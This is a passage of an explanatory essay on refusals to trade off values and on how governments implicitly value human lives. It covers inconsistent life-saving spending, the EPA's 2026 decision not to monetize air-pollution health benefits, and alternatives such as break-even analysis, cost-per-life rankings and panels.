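Baron and Leshner treat many refusals to trade as mistakes, like agreeing that all apples are red without stopping to think of green ones. They propose a kind of "cognitive therapy", in which an interviewer asks for exceptions and describes cases with small amounts and low probabilities until people see that they are willing to trade. Tetlock and colleagues think a refusal that looks stubborn to an economist can be a principled defence of something sacred. Raz and other philosophers have defended refusal on similar grounds. On this view, a survey that lets respondents give only a price fails to record their belief that nobody should set one.

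If refusals are mistakes, they should become rarer when people think longer or see the alternatives side by side. Bartels (2008) found that side-by-side comparison does affect judgments. People who judged a harmful decision alone were influenced by whether they endorsed moral rules. When people judged two decisions together, the total harm affected their approval, and it no longer mattered whether somebody had caused the harm or only allowed it.

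More time to think seems to help less. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (2023) put moral questions to about 1,500 people. Some had to answer within 10 or 35 seconds, while others took more than twice as long on average, and the two groups' judgments did not differ significantly. People with protected values aren't careless in general either. Tanner and Medin's *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (2004) described the same environmental outcomes in positive or negative terms, and the wording swayed people with few protected values but not people with strong ones.

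If refusing a trade is a moral judgment, it should depend on what is being exchanged and who is exchanging it, however easy the calculation is. The story of Robert supports this view, since choosing between two boys is surely no easier than choosing between a boy and $1 million, yet people wanted him to take his time over the boys. The wheat example is harder to explain on this view, because people who reject a trade on principle shouldn't accept it once the risk is small enough. A defender could reply that moral rules give way when little harm is at stake, but would then have to say how much harm is too much.

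Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked 500 people to compare treatments, one more effective and the other better for patients' quality of life. Participants gave more weight to effectiveness when they had to supply a number that would make the two equally ethical than when they simply chose between them. The two methods therefore gave different rates for the same kind of trade, as also happens with the weights that health economists give to illnesses. Anyone who thinks people have a true rate must explain which method finds it, but if people construct a rate when asked, there may be no true rate to find.

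In *The Price of Our Values* (2025), the economists Landier and Thesmar partly agree with both sides. According to MIT Sloan's *Can we afford our morals?*, their surveys show that people will pay to uphold their values, although the amounts vary widely. But they also argue that money can't make up for every moral harm. Economists often defend free trade by saying that the winners could compensate the losers. Landier and Thesmar reply that free trade would still divide the population into winners and losers, which many people object to in itself. A survey of how much compensation the losers would want can miss this objection.

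Asking about outcomes that nobody chooses could separate the two explanations. Baron and Leshner suggest a similar test, in which people imagine that the harm came from natural causes. An interviewer could describe two epidemics, one that kills 100 people and one that blinds 5,000, and ask which is worse news, then whether a minister may divert money from preventing the first to preventing the second. If people refuse trades because they follow rules about acts, many will say that the blindness is worse news and still forbid the minister to move the money. If they refuse because they hold exaggerated beliefs about the value of life, the same people will at first say that no amount of blindness is as bad as a death, and will change their minds about both questions when the interviewer offers counterexamples. Neither result would justify the answers of the students who required 100,000 lives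 to be saved when 9,000 would have been enough for them had fewer people been in danger. They were comparing lives with lives, and no moral rule makes a life worth less because more people are in danger.

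## What happens when no rate is stated

The students who set those targets wrote down their numbers, so anyone could compare them. A government that refuses to put a value on life leaves no such record, but it still funds some safety measures and rejects others. Many economists say these decisions imply a rate, which would mean that refusing to state one only hides it. They reason that an agency that pays $10 million to prevent one death must value preventing it at $10 million or more, and an agency that won't pay $1 million to prevent a death must value preventing it at $1 million or less.

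### Two decisions by one county

Suppose a county council has $20 million and has to choose between two programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Deaths prevented | Decision | Implied value of preventing a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a chemical from the water | $20 million | 2 | Funded | At least $10 million |
| Crash barriers on dangerous roads | $20 million | 20 | Rejected | At most $1 million |

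No single value fits both decisions. If the council moved the money from filters to barriers, 18 more people would live and taxpayers would pay the same.

The case for moving the money assumes only that a death on the road is as bad as a death from bad water, so it doesn't depend on any price for a life. A councillor who thinks life is beyond price therefore has at least as much reason to move the money as an economist does. An official who accepts any value from $500,000 to $12 million per death could defend each decision separately, but the two decisions together would still result in 18 avoidable deaths.

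This shows that inconsistency is harmful. It doesn't show what a life is worth, because a council that applied a limit of $100,000 or $50 million everywhere would be just as consistent as one that applied $1 million. It also doesn't show that any councillor believes either implied value. Perhaps nobody told them how many deaths each programme would prevent, or state law required the filters and left the barriers optional. Different people may also have made the decisions. If every member of a water board would pay $10 million to prevent a death, and every member of a highways committee would refuse to pay $1 million, the two bodies can produce this result even though each member is consistent.

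The filters may also do good that a count of deaths leaves out. If they prevent 200 cases of kidney disease, and the council thinks ten such cases are as bad as a death, they do as much good as preventing 22 deaths and are the better use of the money. Or the council may think it owes people more protection from water they have to drink than from roads on which they can slow down. Both defences are respectable. But if the council offers the first, it has stated a rate between kidney disease and death. If it offers the second, it can be asked how many extra road deaths it would accept to uphold the principle.

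### Five hundred life-saving measures

In 1995 the policy analyst Tammy Tengs and colleagues published the best-known search for such inconsistencies, *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*. They collected American estimates for 587 measures and calculated the net cost of each per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median was $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for measures against injuries and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances, in 1993 dollars.

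Tengs and John Graham then estimated how many lives were being lost because of this pattern of spending. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), they examined 185 measures that together cost the country about $21.4 billion a year and prevented about 56,700 deaths. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective of these measures would have prevented about 60,200 more. Graham called the difference "statistical murder".

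The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling found that most of the environmental measures among the 185 had never come into force. No money was being spent on them that could be moved elsewhere, so politicians were wrong to quote the 60,200 as the toll of environmental regulation. The data had other weaknesses. Many of the costs were forecasts made before anybody had tried to comply. The analysis counted only deaths, so it left out benefits such as preventing brain damage in children. It also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year saved three decades from now counts less than a quarter as much as one saved today. This makes any measure against slow-growing cancers look poor.

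Moving the money is also harder than the calculation suggests, because private firms pay for most pollution controls. If a paper mill doesn't have to buy a filter, its owners won't spend the savings on vaccinations. So 60,200 is not a reliable estimate of how many people better policy would have saved. But errors of this kind are unlikely to account for a range from a net saving to $10 billion per year of life, and some of the money was certainly buying less safety than it could have.

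### The EPA stops valuing the benefits of cleaner air

In 1981 President Reagan ordered American agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came to measure the benefits of air pollution rules by estimating how many deaths and illnesses each rule would prevent and assigning a dollar value to each death or illness. Most of the benefits came from preventing deaths caused by fine particles (soot) and ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

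In January, the EPA announced in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) that it was no longer putting a dollar value on the health effects of soot and ozone. The analysis covers gas turbines, which burn fuel to generate power and emit nitrogen oxides that help form both pollutants. It valued the new rule's savings to industry, after costs, at $33.8 million to $87 million over eight years, but described the health effects, including premature death, only in words. When the agency proposed stricter limits in 2024, it had valued their health benefits at $107 million to $505 million, as Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups pointed out in a petition against the final rule.

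EPA said that its earlier estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision", and that it should have published ranges instead of single figures. It said that the effect of further cuts was harder to judge because pollution had already fallen so far. When the agency lacked a detailed model, it had multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average value per ton, although the harm a ton does depends on the weather and on who lives nearby. It also doubted whether to count benefits in places where the air already met national standards. Until it had more confidence in its models, it would report emissions without putting a dollar value on them.

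Critics accused the agency of valuing lives at nothing. A spokesperson answered that "not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" the health effects, and added that the previous administration had also left many pollutants without a dollar value (Jacobo, 2026, *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution*). Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush, made a similar point in WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*. Courts require the agency to consider both costs and benefits but have never told it how, and some of its rules on hazardous pollutants assess health effects without giving them a dollar value.

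The spokesperson was right in principle. An official can judge that preventing 50 deaths is worth a given cost without converting the deaths into money, just as a person can rank two harms without a common unit. But the official needs an estimate of the deaths, and the turbine analysis didn't provide one. It gave tons of emissions, and Robinson writes in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that we learn "almost nothing about health impacts" from those. Estimating deaths from emissions requires working out who breathes the pollution and what it does to them, and the agency had left out that work along with the prices.

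### The rebuttal from Resources for the Future

Later that month, Hubbell and Krupnick answered the agency point by point for Resources for the Future, an economic research institute. They say that the agency has reported the uncertainty in its estimates for decades. Its software produces a range for the number of deaths as well as a best guess. In 2002 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended a better treatment of uncertainty, and the agency responded by systematically questioning experts about how strongly soot affects death rates. (Hubbell led the team that built the software and so has a stake in its reputation, but outside panels reviewed the methods repeatedly.)

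Hubbell and Krupnick reply that a national air quality standard is a policy decision about how much risk to allow, and that people still die from pollution below it. Nearly all the experts the agency consulted thought the evidence supported a straight-line relationship between pollution and deaths, with no safe level, although there is less evidence about the cleanest air. Hubbell and Krupnick also defend counting benefits that a rule wasn't designed to produce. Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel, and it also saved lives. It would be strange to leave those lives out of an assessment of the limit because its aim was to save fuel.

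Their best point is that forecasts of what a rule will cost are uncertain too, partly because firms find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. The turbine analysis has one paragraph acknowledging this, but still gives the costs in dollars. If uncertainty is a reason to leave out one side of the comparison, it is also a reason to leave out the other. The agency's objections to average values per ton have some merit, but they are reasons to use wider ranges and better models. A range of $107 million to $505 million is wide, but it is still far more informative to an official than no estimate.

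### How matters stood in late 2026

The agency did the same again in February, when it repealed tighter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. In its analysis, the agency listed heart attacks, strokes and lung cancer among the effects of breathing in particles and stated that it "did not quantify or monetize" them, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. A group of Democratic-led states and localities challenged the repeal in March, as Bloomberg Law's *Blue States Join Challenge to EPA Power Plant Emissions Rule* (2026) reports.

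Environmental and health groups had already sued over the turbine rule. They object that the agency counted the cost of pollution controls to industry but refused to count what cleaner air would save, according to NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*. The oil and gas industry also challenged the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026).

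In a separate case, the agency asked a federal appeals court in 2025 to strike down its own 2024 standard for soot, arguing partly that its previous leaders had failed to consider the costs to business. The court unanimously refused in June 2026, leaving the standard in place for now (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). After faulting the soot standard for ignoring costs, the agency issued two other rules early in 2026 without estimating their health benefits.

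Outside researchers have tried to supply the missing figures. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the rollback of greenhouse gas standards for cars and power plants, together with a planned weakening of other vehicle standards, would cause 95,000 premature deaths from air pollution between 2032 and 2050. For power plants alone, it valued the lost health benefits at more than double the agency's expected savings. Both figures are forecasts, and models that predict pollution a quarter of a century ahead could easily be wrong by a wide margin. But the expected savings would exceed the health losses only if those losses were less than half the estimate.

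### The case against numbers

Before 2026, the best-known complaints about false precision came from people who wanted stricter rules. The political scientist Steven Kelman made several of them in *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique* (1981). He argued that an act, such as keeping a promise, can be right even if its costs exceed its benefits. He also thought that putting a price on something can reduce its value, because people sometimes show that they value a thing by declaring it not for sale. Finally, he argued that people may want more protection as citizens than they would buy as shoppers, so their private spending may be a poor guide to public policy.

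In a reply, the economist Robert Solow observed that cost-benefit analysis is needed only when people must give up some of one good thing to get more of another. This rebuts the idea that we could protect everything if we stopped counting, but it doesn't address Kelman's point about citizens. A person who never buys organic food may sincerely vote to ban a pesticide, and it isn't obvious that her shopping shows what she really wants. The claim about cheapening is weaker. American agencies have published values for preventing deaths for decades, and it would be hard to show that Americans care less about one another as a result.

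Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling made a more practical objection in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002) and a later book, *Priceless*. Firms can tell an agency what a new filter costs, but estimating the benefits depends on medical research that may not exist yet. A benefit with no number then tends to be left out of the total. When the EPA set a tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water in 2001, for example, it put a dollar value on bladder and lung cancers but not on the heart disease, diabetes and other cancers that arsenic may also cause.

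With Rachel Massey, they later asked how cost-benefit analysis would have treated three decisions that most people now applaud: taking lead out of petrol, keeping dams out of the Grand Canyon, and protecting workers from vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic. They concluded that it would have counted against all three, given what analysts knew at the time. This is good evidence that early analyses miss important benefits. But a better analysis can find those benefits, as happened with lead. By 1985 there was much more evidence of the harm from lead, and the EPA's own cost-benefit study supported removing nearly all of the lead that remained in petrol.

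Numbers can also give people too much confidence. An estimate of the benefits of cleaner air multiplies several uncertain quantities, such as how much exposure will fall, how many deaths that will prevent and what preventing each one is worth. If each of those three could be half or twice the best guess, a benefit estimated at $1 billion could be anything from $125 million to $8 billion. A reader who sees only "$1 billion" won't know that. Sometimes the number is just a hunch, but writing it down still lets other people see which part of it they disagree with.

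The EPA in 2026 and its critics on the left agree that such estimates look more exact than they are, but they draw opposite conclusions because they start from different defaults. Ackerman and Heinzerling would rather have firms install the best pollution controls available, which would protect the public even when the numbers are missing. If an agency imposes a control only when the benefits justify the cost, missing numbers favour the polluter. Robinson warns that leaving out the health benefits creates a false impression that they are zero. Ackerman and Heinzerling had likewise complained that things left uncounted are neglected.

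Requiring the best controls doesn't avoid the comparison either. The law on turbines requires the agency to base its limits on the best system for reducing emissions, "taking into account the cost". In 2024 the agency proposed limits based on catalytic equipment for several kinds of turbine. In 2026 it kept them for only one kind, partly because of the expense, which meant deciding how much expense was too much.

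### Break-even analysis

When a value is uncertain, we can ask how large it would have to be to justify the decision. This method gave the break-even weight for the Civil War, and American agencies use it for benefits they can't price. The arsenic limit cost about $206 million a year, and the benefits with a dollar value were worth $140 million to $198 million. The limit was therefore worth having if preventing heart disease, diabetes and other harms was worth at least the difference, which was $8 million to $66 million a year.

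The method works best when the answer is extreme. For the 2024 soot standard, Robinson gives central estimates for the year 2032 of about $590 million in costs and 2,000 or more deaths prevented. That is at most

$590 million ÷ 2,000 = $295,000 per death

and it ignores every heart attack and asthma attack the standard prevents. Hardly anyone who accepted that estimate would call it too much to pay for a life. We can also turn the calculation round. At $13.2 million per death, the value that the Department of Transportation uses, the standard breaks even if it prevents 45 deaths, so it would pass even if the agency had overestimated the deaths prevented more than forty times over. At $2 million per death it would have to prevent 295. The agency's worries about precision make no difference to a case like this.

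If the break-even value is $8 million per death, the differences between official estimates of the value of preventing a death matter a great deal, because some are above that figure and some are below it. The official still has to decide whether $8 million is too much, which is the question she started with. She can use break-even analysis to identify the cases that require a precise rate, but not to find the rate.

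### Cost per life saved

An agency can also rank measures by cost per death prevented and fund them in order, starting with the lowest, until its budget runs out. Nobody has to state what preventing a death is worth. With this method, the county in the first example would have chosen the barriers. Tengs and colleagues used a version that counts years of life instead of deaths.

Somebody still has to choose the unit, and the choice can reverse the ranking. For example, two measures might cost the same, but one prevents the deaths of ten people aged about 80 with five years left each, and the other prevents the deaths of four children with 70 years left each. The first saves more lives, but the second saves 280 years of life compared with 50. A measure that mainly prevents blindness cannot be ranked in either unit unless the agency decides how much blindness is as bad as a death.

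The agency also can't tell from the ranking where to stop. A fixed budget settles that, but whoever sets the budget has decided, knowingly or not, how much to spend on the last life saved. Regulators have no such budget, because the firms they regulate pay most of the bill. They need a rate to use as a limit, like the one England's health service uses for new drugs.

### Separate units

Some critics of pricing want agencies to list each effect in its own unit and let officials weigh the list as a whole. A list shows deaths separately instead of combining them into a total, and it lets officials reject any option that is worse than another on every line. It doesn't help them choose when each option is better on some lines and worse on others.

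The turbine rule is a good example. The catalytic equipment uses ammonia to break down nitrogen oxides, and a little of the ammonia escapes and helps to form soot. The final rule required less of this equipment than the proposal did. The petition by Environmental Defense Fund and the other groups gives the expected effects in 2032:

| Pollutant | Proposed limits | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 2,659 tons less | 15 to 296 tons less |
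| Ammonia | 232 tons more | 54 tons more |

Compared with the proposal, the final rule spares the air 178 tons of ammonia and adds at least 2,363 tons of nitrogen oxides. The agency counted the ammonia as a reason to require less of the equipment. For that to be the better result for health, a ton of ammonia would have to do more than 13 times as much harm as a ton of nitrogen oxides:

2,363 ÷ 178 = 13.3

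The agency never said that it does. In its 2024 analysis, it had estimated the harm from both pollutants in dollars, and according to the petitioners, the benefit of cutting nitrogen oxides clearly outweighed the harm from the ammonia. Tons were the wrong unit because a pollutant's weight matters only for the harm it does. Both pollutants help form soot, so estimating the deaths each causes would have worked nearly as well as using dollars.

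### Panels

A panel can weigh things that a formula leaves out, such as whether a risk falls on people who never agreed to it, and give its reasons. Oregon moved toward this approach after the public outcry over its first list of treatments. Its commission sorted treatments into 17 broad categories, ranked the categories drawing on what people had said at public meetings, and then moved individual treatments up or down by hand. Legislators decided how far down the list the state would pay for treatments.

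The new list was more sensible, but it still contained rates. Whenever the commissioners moved one treatment above another, they judged that it did more good or mattered more for some other reason, and a patient who lost out could ask why. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, saying that its ranking undervalued the lives of disabled people. Critics make the same complaint about QALYs.

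Panel members also have the same biases as everyone else. People who ignore the number of lives at stake in a survey may well ignore it in a meeting, especially if nobody gives them the numbers. Giving them a reliable estimate of deaths, illnesses and costs should help, and they can then disagree about the weights instead of the facts. But if one panel decides about water and another about roads, they can repeat the county's mistake without anybody noticing. To check, somebody would have to divide what each panel spent by the number of deaths it prevented.
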